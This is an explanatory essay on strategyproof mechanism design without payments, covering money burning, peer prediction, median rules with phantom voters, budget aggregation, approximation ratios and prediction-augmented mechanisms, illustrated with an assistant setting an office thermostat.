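A payment keeps people honest because it costs them something, whether or not anyone receives the money. An assistant could therefore impose a pointless wait or give slower service instead of charging users. *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* (Hartline and Roughgarden, 2008) studies this idea for computer systems, which can delay traffic or make users perform useless computations.

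The waste is a real loss. Suppose two people want one place on a network that is worth 10 to the first and 6 to the second. A VCG auction gives the place to the first person and makes them waste 6, which leaves a benefit of 4. A lottery wastes nothing and leaves an average benefit of 8. The auction does better only if one person values the place more than three times as much as the other.

Waste is more useful when many people compete for few places. With one place and 1,024 people, a simple mechanism from Hartline and Roughgarden always preserves at least 1/22 of the highest value, while a lottery guarantees only 1/1,024. In general, the share that a wasteful mechanism can guarantee shrinks with the logarithm of the number of people per place, and no mechanism can avoid that. For some common distributions of values, a plain lottery, which wastes nothing, is the best choice. These results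 are about handing out places, so they don't carry over directly to a decision that everyone shares, such as a temperature.

Using waiting time in place of payments also requires the designer to know how much each person minds the wait. Ten minutes may matter little to Ana but make Carla miss her train. If the assistant guesses wrong, the incentive to be honest fails, as it did when the assistant misjudged the value of a degree. Making people wait also gives more influence to those with time to spare.

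### Why peer prediction still needs a reward

When nobody can check a labeler's answer, a developer can compare it with someone else's. Peer prediction scores each labeler by how well their answer predicts another labeler's answer to the same question. Suppose two labelers judge whether a reply is harmful, and each expects the other to reach the same judgment 80% of the time. If the other answers honestly, an honest answer matches 80% of the time and a false one 20%. If each match pays R euros, an honest answer earns 0.6R euros more on average than a false one.

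Hao and Duan list peer prediction among the non-monetary methods, but its reward must still be worth something to the labeler, even if it isn't money. If a labeler would pay 2 euros to push the model their way on this question, the reward R must be worth more than 3.33 euros. Without a reward, the score doesn't change the labeler's incentives. Even with one, honesty is only one equilibrium, since labelers who all answer "harmless" also match every time. Peer prediction also works best for judgments about something both people can see. Carla's ideal temperature is little help in predicting Ana's, so a score for agreement would mostly teach Carla to guess Ana's answer.

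Hao and Duan's own mechanism rewards workers with future influence instead of payments. Workers report, for example, how likely a road is to be congested, and the platform later gives more weight to those who were accurate. This requires a fact to check the reports against, such as a reading from one of the nearly 40,000 traffic detectors in California's roads. There is no comparable way to check what Carla says her ideal temperature is.

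## When do restricted preferences make honest reporting safe?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to the median here because preferences about a thermostat have a restricted shape. They are *single-peaked*, which means that the options lie on a line and each person has one ideal point and prefers the nearer of any two options on the same side of it. The economist Duncan Black described this pattern in 1948. The definition doesn't restrict how people compare options on opposite sides of their ideal point, so someone who wants 20 and hates the cold may prefer 27 to 18.

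Only 512 of the 3,628,800 ways to rank ten options are single-peaked on a given line. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the general formula, 2^(m−1) for m options. The survey also gives a quick test: among any three options, the one between the other two on the line must not be anyone's last choice. The lunch vote fails this test however the assistant lines up the dishes, because noodles, pizza and salad are each somebody's last choice.

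### Why the median is safe, even against groups

The reason Carla can't gain under the median holds for any odd number of people. Let m be the median of their true ideals. Anyone whose ideal is above m can only lower the result by lying, and anyone whose ideal is below m can only raise it. A person whose ideal is exactly m already has what they want.

Suppose a group lies together and the result rises above m. More than half of all the true ideals were at or below m, so the median can rise only if at least one of those people reported a number above m. That person belongs to the group, and the lie has moved the result further from their ideal. Every joint lie that changes the result therefore harms at least one of the liars. The others could still compensate that person. For example, Carla can get her 25 degrees if she buys Ben lunch and he agrees to report 25 too.

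Neither proof depends on how strongly anyone feels, so the median, unlike VCG, doesn't require knowing what a degree is worth to each person. But the median can't give Carla more weight if she suffers more than the others.

The median also avoids the cycle of majority preferences in the lunch example. Ana and Ben would vote for 20 degrees over any warmer setting, and Ben and Carla would vote for it over any cooler one.

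Other restrictions on preferences can help much less. Suppose the office is deciding where to put a noisy printer along a corridor, and everyone wants it as far as possible from their own desk. Each person now has one worst point instead of one best point. Elkind and colleagues report that strategyproof rules for such preferences can choose only between the two ends of the line.

### Phantom voters

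With two people there is no middle report. If Ana wants 18, Carla wants 25 and the assistant takes the midpoint, honest answers give 21.5, but Carla can raise this to 24 by saying 30. Adding a fixed ballot and taking the median solves this. With a ballot at 20, the median of 18, 20 and 25 is 20, and neither Ana nor Carla can get a better result by lying.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, proved that fixed ballots yield every reasonable strategyproof rule on a line. Suppose a rule treats everyone alike and is efficient, meaning that it never picks a setting when another would suit somebody better and nobody worse. The rule is strategyproof exactly when there are n − 1 fixed points, a₁ to aₙ₋₁, such that

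f(t₁, …, tₙ) = median(t₁, …, tₙ, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The fixed points act like the ballots of extra people, so economists call them *phantom voters*. Without the efficiency condition, there are n + 1 phantoms for n real people, enough to outvote them. For example, four phantoms at 20 would keep a three-person office at 20 degrees whatever anyone said.

*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) explains why there are no other rules. Suppose a strategyproof rule gives 20 when Ana, Ben and Carla report 18, 20 and 25. The result must stay at 20 if Ana reports 10 instead of 18. If it fell, some people with an ideal of 18 would gain by claiming 10. If it rose, people with an ideal of 10 would gain by claiming 18. By the same reasoning, Carla's 25 can become 30 without changing the result. Only Ben's report is now away from the ends of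 the dial, and he can move the result anywhere between what the rule gives for 10, 10 and 30 and what it gives for 10, 30 and 30. The whole rule therefore follows from its results when each person reports an end of the dial. For three people, efficiency leaves two such results open, and these are the phantoms.

For averaging, the fixed numbers that reproduce the equilibrium, called phantoms, are 16.67 and 23.33. For n people and a dial that runs from d to D, Novikov gives the phantoms as (kd + (n − k)D)/n, where k is the number of people who report d. The same method works for any procedure whose result rises continuously with every report and equals the shared answer when everyone agrees.

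The designer can use phantoms to express a policy:

| Phantoms for three people | Result for ideals of 18, 20 and 25 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 30 | 20 | Plain median |
| 16.67 and 23.33 | 20 | Equilibrium of averaging |
| 10 and 10 | 18 | Lowest report wins |
| 21 and 21 | 21 | Default of 21, unless all three want it warmer or all three want it cooler |

Placing fewer phantoms at the default makes it easier to change. With five people and phantoms at 10, 21, 21 and 30, the thermostat moves from 21 only if at least four of the five want to move it in the same direction. The lowest-report rule might suit a decision about how much an assistant may spend without asking, since any one person can keep the limit low and nobody gains by reporting a figure other than the one they prefer.

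### Several settings at once

Most assistants have more than one setting. The simplest extension, the *coordinate-wise median*, takes the median of each setting separately. It is strategyproof if moving any one setting toward a person's ideal always helps them, whatever the other settings are. This condition, a form of *separability*, can easily fail.

Suppose the office also has a fan. Ana wants 18 degrees and Ben wants 26, both with the fan off. Carla would most like 25 degrees with the fan on, but with the fan off she would rather have 20. If all three report honestly, the medians are 25 degrees and no fan. If Carla claims to want 20, she gets 20 degrees and no fan, which she prefers. The assistant could avoid this by settling the fan before asking about temperature, but Carla might then base her fan vote on the temperature she expects each outcome to lead to.

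A wider family of rules, which Salvador Barberà, Faruk Gul and Ennio Stacchetti called *generalized median voter schemes*, lets the designer treat people differently. For each point on a dial, the designer lists the groups that can push the result at least that far. The result is the highest point where the people who want at least that much form one of the listed groups. Under the plain median, any two of the three people are enough at every point. If Ana has a health condition, the designer could require her support for anything above 23. If her ideal is 18 and the others' are 26 and 27, the office would then get 23 instead of 26. Honesty remains safe as long as adding people to a group never weakens it and a group that can reach one point can also reach every lower point. Describing such a rule in full takes 2ⁿ numbers for n people, more than a million for an office of twenty, so only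 simple exceptions like Ana's seem practical.

When an assistant has several settings, taking the median of each one can give a result that everyone likes less than some alternative. Suppose its replies have sliders from 0 to 1 for humor, detail and formality. Ana wants only humor (1, 0, 0), Ben only detail (0, 1, 0) and Carla only formality (0, 0, 1). *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) points out that the coordinate-wise median is then (0, 0, 0). In straight-line distance, this is 1 unit from each person's ideal, while setting every slider to one third would be only 0.82 units away. The three could get this compromise by all reporting it, so the median no longer protects against groups that misreport together. But if people measure distance by adding up the gaps on the three sliders, the median is still 1 unit from each ideal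 and the compromise is 1.33 units away. Whether everyone prefers the compromise therefore depends on how people trade off one slider against another, which the assistant usually doesn't know.

Yes-or-no questions are a special case in which each question is decided by majority vote. Suppose Ana wants meetings recorded, Ben wants daily reminders and Carla wants shared calendars, and each objects to the other two features. A majority rejects each feature. If each person values their own feature at 3 and each of the others at -1, switching on all three would give everyone a net benefit of 1 instead of 0. Separate votes are still strategyproof here, but they wouldn't be if, for example, Carla wanted recordings only when calendars were shared.

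### The geometric median

The *geometric median* handles all the settings together by choosing the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to everyone's reports. In the slider example, it gives one third for each. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe it as the point where everyone's pulls cancel, when each report pulls with the same force at any distance. Exaggerating a report by moving it directly away from the geometric median therefore leaves the result unchanged, as *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) notes.

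A person can still benefit by changing the direction of their report. In an example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues, one of three people, Ben, has an ideal so far to the right that Ben's pull always points right. Three equal pulls cancel only when they are 120 degrees apart, so the result must lie on a fixed line that starts at Ana's ideal, and Carla's report determines how far along the line it falls. If Carla is honest, the direction from the result to her ideal makes a 60-degree angle with that line. Suppose this leaves the result 10 units from her ideal. The nearest point on the line is 8.7 units from her ideal, and she can move the result there by reporting a slightly different point, so honesty leaves her about 15% further from her ideal than the best lie.

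The proportional gain has no upper limit in the worst case, which arises when the other reports lie almost along one line. For large groups, El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove a bound that depends on how unevenly opinions spread. They assume that people's reports come independently from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions. Let Λ be the ratio between the strongest and weakest curvature of the average distance around the result. With enough people, honesty almost certainly leaves a person at most a fraction α further from their ideal than the best lie, where

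(1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1 ≤ α ≤ Λ − 1

If opinions spread equally in all directions, Λ is 1 and the gain disappears. If Λ is 4, α is between 0.25 and 3, and adding more people doesn't reduce α.

One report among thousands can barely move the result, so even a large proportional gain from lying is a tiny distance, and only people whose ideal is already very close to the result can achieve it. Groups that lie together are more of a concern. El-Mhamdi and colleagues simulated 500,000 reports on two issues, plus 5,000 people who shared one ideal and lied in the same way. The group's proportional gain grew as the spread of opinion on one issue increased relative to the other.

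In the worst case, the best lie is a report closer to the line along which most people disagree. If everyone lied this way, the reports would cluster more tightly around that line, which would give people even more reason to lie, and the less divisive issues would hardly count. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest rescaling the space to weaken pulls along the divisive dimension. With the right rescaling, the gain from lying vanishes in large groups, but they don't establish how to find that rescaling or whether it always exists.

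### Dividing a budget

Separate medians also fail when the settings must add up to a fixed total, because the medians may not add up to it. Suppose a team has 10 hours to divide among training, planning and social events. Ana wants 0, 5 and 5 hours, Ben wants 5, 5 and 0, and Carla wants 9, 0 and 1. The medians are 5, 5 and 1, which add up to 11 hours instead of 10.

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues solve this in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) by moving the phantoms. In the version they call independent markets, each activity gets four phantoms, at 0, x, 2x and 3x hours, and x rises from zero until the three medians add up to 10. Here this happens when x is 2, which puts the phantoms at 0, 2, 4 and 6 hours and the medians at 4, 4 and 2 hours.

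Freeman and colleagues prove that letting the phantoms depend on the reports doesn't give people anything new to manipulate. Their proof splits the effect of a lie into two steps. Suppose Carla claims to want 5, 0 and 5 hours.

1. Hold the phantoms still. Each median can then only stay where it is or move away from Carla's ideal, as on a single dial. Social events rise from 2 hours to 4, and Carla wanted 1. Her total distance from her ideal grows from 10 hours to 12.
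2. Let the phantoms move. The medians now add up to 12 hours, so the phantoms fall until each activity has 3.33. This step removes 2 hours in total, so it can bring the plan at most 2 hours closer to Carla's ideal. In fact it brings it only 0.67 closer, leaving her 11.33 hours away.

The second step can at most undo the first, as long as an hour too many or too few matters equally in every activity. If Carla minded an hour of planning more than three times as much as an hour of anything else, this same lie would leave her better off. The assumption is reasonable for identical hours or euros, but much weaker when the list includes something a person can't stand.

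The independent markets rule is also proportional in a limited sense. When each person wants only one activity, it divides the hours according to how many people want each. If six people want only training, three only planning and one only social events, the activities get 6, 3 and 1 hours. A rule that minimizes total distance is also strategyproof, but it would give all the hours to training. Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation*, cite a 2025 proof that no strategyproof rule is both efficient and proportional, even in this limited sense. Their rule, UtilProp, achieves at least as much welfare on every set of reports as any other proportional rule with moving phantoms. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024) constructs a strategyproof rule without moving phantoms, but according to Cembrano and colleagues, no known rule of this kind that treats all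 people and all projects alike is proportional.

### Do people's preferences have this shape?

Temperature is a more favorable case than meeting times. Suppose a meeting can start at 9:00, 12:00 or 16:00. Ana prefers 9:00, would accept 16:00 and has a lunch appointment at noon. Ben wants noon and Carla wants 16:00. The median is noon, Ana's worst option. If Ana claims to want 16:00, the median becomes 16:00, which she prefers to noon. Preferences about caution can also have two peaks, since some users would rather get either a full answer or a clear refusal than a vague reply in between. Tone mixes warmth, bluntness and formality, so people may not agree on a single order for the choices.

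Real rankings are often not single-peaked. *Recognizing Single-Peaked Preferences on an Arbitrary Graph* (2020) tested 25 usable files from PrefLib, a public collection of preference data, and found that none was single-peaked on any line. But 20 of those files contained judges' rankings of figure skaters, who have no natural order along a line, so the result is weak evidence about settings on a dial. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) cites an earlier measurement in which most elections were far from single-peaked.

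The test is also strict, since one unusual ranking can make a group fail. If every ranking of three options is equally likely, three people have a 78% chance of fitting some line, but ten people have a 5% chance. Lackner and Lackner (2015), in *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*, prove that single-peaked groups are very unlikely when rankings are random, and find them considerably more likely in a model where people's rankings resemble each other.

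To judge when honesty is safe, it is more useful to measure the largest share of people whose preferences are single-peaked on the same line. The median's guarantee applies to each person separately, whatever the others report. In the meeting example, Ana has a reason to lie, but Ben and Carla don't. If 80% of a group has single-peaked preferences on the line the assistant uses, honesty is safe for that 80%.

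*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) applied this measure to Deliberative Polls, where a random sample of citizens spends a weekend discussing an issue and questioning experts. The share of participants whose preferences fit a common line generally rose after the discussions, although agreement on what to do did not. It rose more on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have learned more. Participants choosing between coal, gas and wind power, for example, might come to see them as points on a line from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive. An assistant could encourage this by explaining a setting's trade-offs before asking about it. But with three options and no ties, at least two thirds of any group fits some line, so a share of 70% would be close to the minimum.

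Fickinger and colleagues reject this approach for assistants that learn from demonstrations, because the reward functions behind real behavior usually have several peaks. Their objection is convincing for complete plans of action. For example, a delivery robot can pass a desk on the left or the right, and everyone prefers either route to the one through the middle. The objection is less convincing when the assistant can break the plan into simpler questions. Honest reporting is safe if people choose the side by majority vote, because there are only two options. Preferences about how far to stay from the desk are probably single-peaked, so using the median is also safe, as long as nobody's preferred distance depends on the side.

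## How much welfare does a strategyproof rule give up?

If the goal is the lowest total discomfort in the office, choosing the median gives up no welfare. Moving the dial away from the median takes it further from more than half of the people and closer to fewer than half, so no other setting has a lower total. With most other goals, always choosing the best decision would give somebody a reason to lie, so the designer has to accept a worse decision to get honest answers.

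Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, proposed a way to measure how much welfare a strategyproof rule gives up. They look for the strategyproof mechanism without payments that has the best *approximation ratio*. When the goal is to minimize something such as discomfort, this ratio is the amount the mechanism produces divided by the lowest possible amount, in the case where that fraction is largest. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and a ratio of 2 means that people may suffer up to twice as much as necessary. Their example is facility location, such as choosing where on a street to build a library when everyone wants it close to home. Setting the thermostat is the same problem, with temperatures in place of locations. Researchers have since applied the same measure to RLHF and to classifiers that learn from labels given by people with a stake in the result.

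### Protecting the person who is worst off

If the assistant wants to minimize the largest distance, the best setting is 21.5, midway between Ana and Carla, which leaves each of them 3.5 degrees away. But people can gain by exaggerating when the assistant uses the midpoint, as they could when only Ana and Carla shared the dial. The median removes that incentive but leaves Carla 5 degrees away, 1.43 times the optimum.

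The median's ratio never exceeds 2, because nobody can be further from the median than the gap between the lowest and highest ideals, and even the best setting leaves someone half that gap away. Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule has a better guarantee. Suppose Ana wants 18, Carla wants 26, and a rule whose ratio is always below 2 picks 23. If Carla wanted 23 instead, the rule would have to pick something strictly between 18 and 23, since either end would leave one of them 5 degrees away when 2.5 was possible. But Carla could then get exactly 23 by claiming to want 26, so the rule isn't strategyproof. The same argument works for any other setting the rule could pick between 18 and 26.

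A lottery brings the ratio down to 1.5. The assistant chooses the lowest report with probability 1/4, the highest with probability 1/4 and their midpoint with probability 1/2. In the office, these are 18, 25 and 21.5 degrees. The largest distance from anyone's preferred temperature is 7 degrees at either end and 3.5 at the midpoint, so it averages 7/4 + 7/4 + 3.5/2 = 5.25 degrees, which is 1.5 times the distance at the midpoint.

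Carla can't gain by exaggerating. If she adds d degrees to her report, the top end of the lottery overshoots her ideal by d, which adds d/4 to her average distance from the chosen temperature. The midpoint rises by d/2 and is chosen half the time, so it reduces that average by at most d/4. If she reports less than 25, both the top end and the midpoint move away from her ideal. Ben can change the lottery only by reporting a number outside the range from 18 to 25, and doing so can't reduce his average distance either.

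This balance holds only if each extra degree adds the same discomfort. If Carla's discomfort is the square of the distance from her preferred temperature, saying 27 lowers its expected value from 18.4 to 16.4. The median doesn't depend on this assumption, which is a good reason to prefer it unless the assistant knows how discomfort grows with distance.

No strategyproof lottery can guarantee a ratio below 1.5. Suppose Ana wants 18 degrees and Carla wants 22. Their expected distances from the result add up to at least 4 degrees, so at least one of them, say Carla, has an expected distance of at least 2. Now suppose Carla wants 26 instead. The result must still average at least 2 degrees from 22. Otherwise, Carla could have got a closer result when she wanted 22 by claiming 26. But 22 is now the midpoint, and every degree away from it adds a degree to the largest distance. That distance therefore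 averages at least 6 degrees, which is 1.5 times the 4 degrees that choosing 22 would give.

Payments would remove this loss. If a degree is worth one euro to everyone, the assistant can use the true midpoint and charge each person one euro for every degree their report moves it.

### Several settings, or several thermostats

With more than one setting, the coordinate-wise median can fail to minimize even the total distance from people's ideals. In the example with sliders for humor, detail and formality, it left Ana, Ben and Carla a total of 3 units from their ideals when 2.45 was possible, a ratio of 1.22. For two sliders, the median's worst-case ratio is √2, about 1.41, and no deterministic strategyproof rule does better.

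Barak (2026) lowered this to 4/π, about 1.27, in *Facility Location Mechanism Design*. His mechanism turns the axes by a random angle and takes the medians along the new axes. For example, the assistant might take medians for "humor plus detail" and "humor minus detail" instead of for humor and detail separately. Nobody's report affects the angle, so the mechanism stays strategyproof, provided that people care about straight-line distance.

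The proof is short. For any pair of perpendicular axes, the coordinate-wise median minimizes the sum of everyone's horizontal and vertical gaps, and that sum is at least the total straight-line distance. Averaged over all angles, the two gaps for a line of length 1 add up to 4/π, so the mechanism's average total distance is at most 4/π times the lowest possible. Barak also proves that a lottery over people's own ideals can't improve on this bound.

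The loss can be far larger when the assistant sets the temperature in two rooms and everyone works in the one closer to their ideal. Suppose one person wants 18 degrees, eight want 20 and one wants 22. The total distance between people's ideals and their room's temperature is lowest, at 2 degrees, with one room at 20 and the other at 18 or 22. If the assistant picks 18 for the other room, the person who wants 22 can claim to want 23. The pair with the lowest total for the reported ideals is then 20 and 23, which leaves the person who lied 1 degree from their true ideal instead of 2.

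Setting the two rooms to the lowest and highest reported temperatures is strategyproof but can give up a lot of welfare. If 98 people want 20, one wants 19 and one wants 30, this rule leaves 98 people 1 degree from what they want, while rooms at 20 and 30 would leave only one person 1 degree away. With n people, the total distance can be up to n − 2 times the minimum possible, and no deterministic strategyproof rule has a better worst-case ratio. *Constant-Approximate and Constant-Strategyproof Two-Facility Location* (2025) points out that this ratio still grows in proportion to n if the rule lets people gain a limited amount by lying.

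Choosing at random helps much more here than it did with one dial. In 2010, Lu and colleagues proposed the Proportional mechanism, which draws one person at random and sets a room to their ideal temperature. It then sets the other room to the ideal of a second person, drawn with probability proportional to how far their ideal is from the first person's. In the office of 100, people's distances from their ideals then add up to about 2 degrees, instead of 98. If Carla exaggerates, the mechanism is more likely to draw her second, but it then sets the room to the temperature she reported, which isn't the one she wants. The worst-case ratio is 4, however many people there are.

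Ma and Peng (2026) were the first to improve on a ratio of 4, reaching 11/3 in *Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier in Strategyproof Two-Facility Location*. They combine the Proportional mechanism with one that draws both people at once, choosing each pair with probability proportional to the distance between them. Each mechanism alone has a ratio of 4, but their worst cases differ. Ma and Peng measure how spread out people are with a number h, which is near 0 when almost everyone is very close to one of the two best settings and near 1 when most are far from both. The Proportional mechanism's ratio is at most 4 − h/2, and the other's is at most 3 + h. Using the Proportional mechanism with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3 gives a ratio of at most 11/3 for any h.

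| Problem | Best ratio without chance | Best ratio with chance |
|---|---|---|
| One dial, total distance | 1 | 1 |
| One dial, largest distance | 2 | 1.5 |
| Two sliders, total straight-line distance | 1.41 | At most 1.27 |
| Two dials, total distance | n − 2 | Between 1.21 and 3.67 |
| Two dials, largest distance | 2 | Between 1.5 and 1.67 |

The welfare loss depends heavily on the details of the problem. *Truthful Two-Facility Location with Candidate Locations in Metric Spaces* (2026) studies a version in which the two facilities must use sites from a fixed list and some people want only one of them. On a line, the best ratio for total distance is exactly 7 for deterministic strategyproof rules. It is between 2.5 and 3 for lotteries that remain strategyproof even if people know the outcome of the draw in advance.

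### Voting with and without distances

An assistant that chooses among restaurants or draft replies may see only people's rankings. Suppose those rankings reflect distances, so that each person and each option has a position in some space and people prefer nearer options. *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich and Postl, 2015) proves that the expected total distance under random dictatorship is then at most 3 − 2/n times the smallest possible total, where n is the number of people. Under a fixed dictator, this ratio can grow without limit as the group gets larger.

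The bound follows from adding distances. Suppose pizza is best for the group, and the assistant draws Ana, whose favorite is noodles. Ben's distance from noodles is at most his distance from pizza, plus Ana's distance from pizza, plus Ana's distance from noodles. Ana is at least as close to noodles as to pizza, so this is at most Ben's distance from pizza plus twice Ana's. Averaged over all possible draws, the group's total distance is at most three times its total distance from pizza. The bound falls by 2/n because the person drawn gets their own favorite, which is no farther from them than pizza. In the thermostat example, random dictatorship gives total distances of 9, 7 or 12 degrees, which average 9.33. That is 1.33 times the optimum, well below the limit of 2.33 for three people.

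Strategyproof rules give up little welfare here. No deterministic rule that uses only rankings can guarantee a ratio below 3, even if it lets people gain by lying. Randomized rules that need not be strategyproof can do better. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (2026) cites work that brought the ratio down to 2.1441, and *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) describes a proof that none can guarantee less than 2.1126. If the options lie on a line, a strategyproof lottery from Feldman, Fiat and Golomb's *On Voting and Facility Location* (2015) has a ratio of 2. The lottery gives the most weight to votes near the middle.

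Without distances, the guarantees become very weak. In *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013) let voters assign any values to the options, as long as the worst gets 0 and the best gets 1. Their ratio is the mechanism's welfare divided by the best possible, so higher is better. Suppose 100 people each have a different favorite dish, value pizza at 0.99 and care for almost nothing else. Random dictatorship gives them a total utility of about 1, while pizza would give them 99. Distances would prevent this, because people who are close to pizza and even closer to their own favorites must also be fairly close to each other's favorites.

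Three quarters of the time, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's strategyproof mechanism picks one of the m options at random. Otherwise, it picks a random voter and then chooses at random from that voter's top √m options. It guarantees at least 0.37 × m^(−3/4) of the highest possible welfare. For 100 options that is 1.2%, compared with 1% for always picking at random. With fewer than 54 options, the formula gives a lower guarantee than picking at random. The mechanism is therefore of little practical use, but no strategyproof rule that uses only rankings can do much better, because its guarantee must shrink at least as fast as m^(−2/3) as the number of options grows.

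Strategyproof rules give up less welfare when there are only three options. The best one that uses only rankings guarantees between 61.6% and 64.1% of the maximum possible welfare, and one that also uses the strength of preferences guarantees more than 66%. No strategyproof mechanism can guarantee 94%. An assistant with a long list of options would probably do better to find a single scale that describes them than to look for a cleverer voting rule.

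### Keeping back part of each share

When people are dividing something among themselves, a mechanism can withhold some of it instead of charging them. Richard Cole, Vasilis Gkatzelis and Gagan Goel built the Partial Allocation mechanism on this idea in 2013. It starts with the proportionally fair division, which maximizes the product of everyone's utilities. Each person then keeps only a fraction of their share, and the rest is discarded. The fraction is the product of the others' utilities in this division, divided by what that product would have been if the division had been made without this person.

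Suppose Ana and Ben share a computer. Ana values the mornings at 9 and the afternoons at 1, while Ben values the mornings at 1 and the afternoons at 9. The fair division gives Ana the mornings and Ben the afternoons. Without Ana, Ben would get the whole computer, worth 10 to him instead of 9, so the rule lets Ana keep nine tenths of the mornings, worth 8.1 to her. Ben likewise keeps nine tenths of the afternoons.

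If the mechanism withheld nothing, Ana could gain by claiming to value the mornings at 4 and the afternoons at 6. She would get all the mornings and a sixth of the afternoons, worth 9.17 to her instead of 9. With withholding, the same lie makes her worse off than telling the truth. It leaves Ben with 7.5 out of a possible 10, so Ana keeps only three quarters of her share, worth 6.9.

Ana always does best by reporting honestly because her final utility is her utility in the fair division times the fraction she keeps. That equals the product of everyone's utilities divided by a number she can't affect, and the mechanism maximizes this product if she is honest. The proof is the same as for VCG, except that it multiplies utilities instead of adding them, and the mechanism withholds hours instead of charging euros. The proof requires half of a share to be worth half as much as the whole share.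 But unlike a mechanism that makes people wait, this one can be run without knowing how much anyone minds the loss, because people lose part of the thing they value.

Partial Allocation gives everyone at least 1/e, about 37%, of the value of their fair share. When many people want the same thing, they get little more than this minimum, and the mechanism wastes almost two thirds of what they want. An equal split would waste nothing and is also strategyproof. In the computer example, an equal split is worth 5 to each person. If Ana and Ben had valued their preferred half of the day at 6 and the other half at 4, Partial Allocation would have given them only 3.6 each. Partial Allocation is worth using only when people's tastes differ a lot.

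### Using a prediction that may be wrong

An assistant can often predict fairly well what people want before it asks them. Agrawal, Balkanski and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-Augmented Mechanism Design*, use such predictions without giving up strategyproofness. They judge a mechanism by its *consistency*, the worst-case ratio when the prediction is right, and its *robustness*, the worst-case ratio however wrong the prediction is.

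To keep the largest distance small on one dial, their rule uses the predicted best setting unless everyone wants it warmer or everyone wants it cooler, in which case it moves to the nearest report. This is the median of the reports and n − 1 phantoms at the prediction, so it is strategyproof. If the prediction is 21.5, the office gets the best possible setting. If the prediction is 28, the office gets 25, which leaves Ana 7 degrees away, twice the optimum. The consistency is 1 and the robustness is 2. No deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee less than 2, so using the prediction doesn't weaken the guarantee. Each degree of error in the prediction adds at most one degree to the largest distance.

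The rule limits the loss by staying between the lowest and highest reports. If all three people wanted 20 degrees and the assistant followed a prediction of 25, everyone would be 5 degrees from their preference, even though 20 would have suited them all. *Learning-Augmented Facility Location Mechanisms for Envy Ratio* (2025), which measures how unequally a decision treats people, also finds no limit to the loss from always following the prediction.

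With a lottery, a designer has to trade off the two guarantees. Balkanski, Gkatzelis and Shahkarami (2024), in *Randomized Strategic Facility Location with Predictions*, prove that for any δ from 0 to 0.5, a strategyproof mechanism with a consistency of 1 + δ can't have a robustness below 2 − δ, even if the prediction covers every person's ideal. A designer can achieve this bound for any such δ by using the earlier lottery with probability 2δ and the prediction rule otherwise. If only these two guarantees matter, there is little reason to mix the two, because the designer should use the prediction when it is more likely right than wrong and ignore it otherwise.

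For total distance with two sliders, Agrawal and colleagues add cn copies of the prediction to the n reports and take the coordinate-wise median. The result is

consistency = √(2c² + 2)/(1 + c), robustness = √(2c² + 2)/(1 − c)

If c is 0, the consistency (the ratio when the prediction is right) and the robustness (the highest ratio a wrong prediction can cause) are both 1.41. If c is 0.5, the consistency falls to 1.05, but the robustness rises to 3.16. No deterministic strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike has a better trade-off. Barak's random rotation improves it slightly for small c, for example lowering the consistency from 1.29 to 1.27 and the robustness from 1.58 to 1.56 when c is 0.1.

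Other results from 2025 are less encouraging for deterministic rules. *Mechanism Design with Outliers and Predictions* (2025) proves that if the assistant may ignore a few outliers when measuring the largest distance, any rule with a consistency below 2 has no upper limit on its robustness ratio, so a wrong prediction can do any amount of harm. *Strategyproof Facility Location with Prediction* (2025) reports the same for two dials if the rule must also resist groups that lie together. *Prediction-Augmented Mechanism Design for Weighted Facility Location* (2025) proves that when some people count for more than others, the loss from a rule with perfect consistency can keep growing as the weights become more unequal.

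All these results assume that people can't influence the prediction. If the assistant bases it on Carla's past requests, she has a reason to exaggerate them. Records from other offices would be safer, but they would probably make the prediction less accurate.

### Rare worst cases and the lack of a common scale

Agrawal and colleagues argue that worst-case analysis can be "unnecessarily pessimistic", and simple calculations support them. If 100 people's ideals are spread evenly over the dial, setting two rooms to the lowest and highest reports causes about twice as much discomfort as necessary, compared with 98 times in the worst case. With one room and the same spread, the median nearly minimizes the largest distance between the setting and anyone's ideal. The lottery's expected largest distance is 1.5 times the minimum, as it is whenever people disagree. The rule with the best guarantee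 can therefore be the worse choice for a typical office. The guarantee matters more to a company that ships one rule to millions of groups it knows nothing about.

The ratios can also overstate how much welfare a strategyproof rule gives up, because they compare each mechanism with an optimum that a manipulable rule would reach only if nobody lied. For example, if the assistant used the midpoint and Ana said 10 and Carla said 30, it would set the dial to 20, which is also the median.

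The lack of a common scale is a more serious objection. The median has a ratio of 1 only if a degree matters equally to everyone. If it matters three times as much to Carla, total discomfort is 17 at 20 degrees and 12 at 25, a ratio of 1.42, and the ratio grows without limit as a degree matters more to her. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen give every voter the same range from 0 to 1, so someone who barely cares about lunch counts as much as someone with a food allergy. They concede that this scale is "arguably ad hoc".

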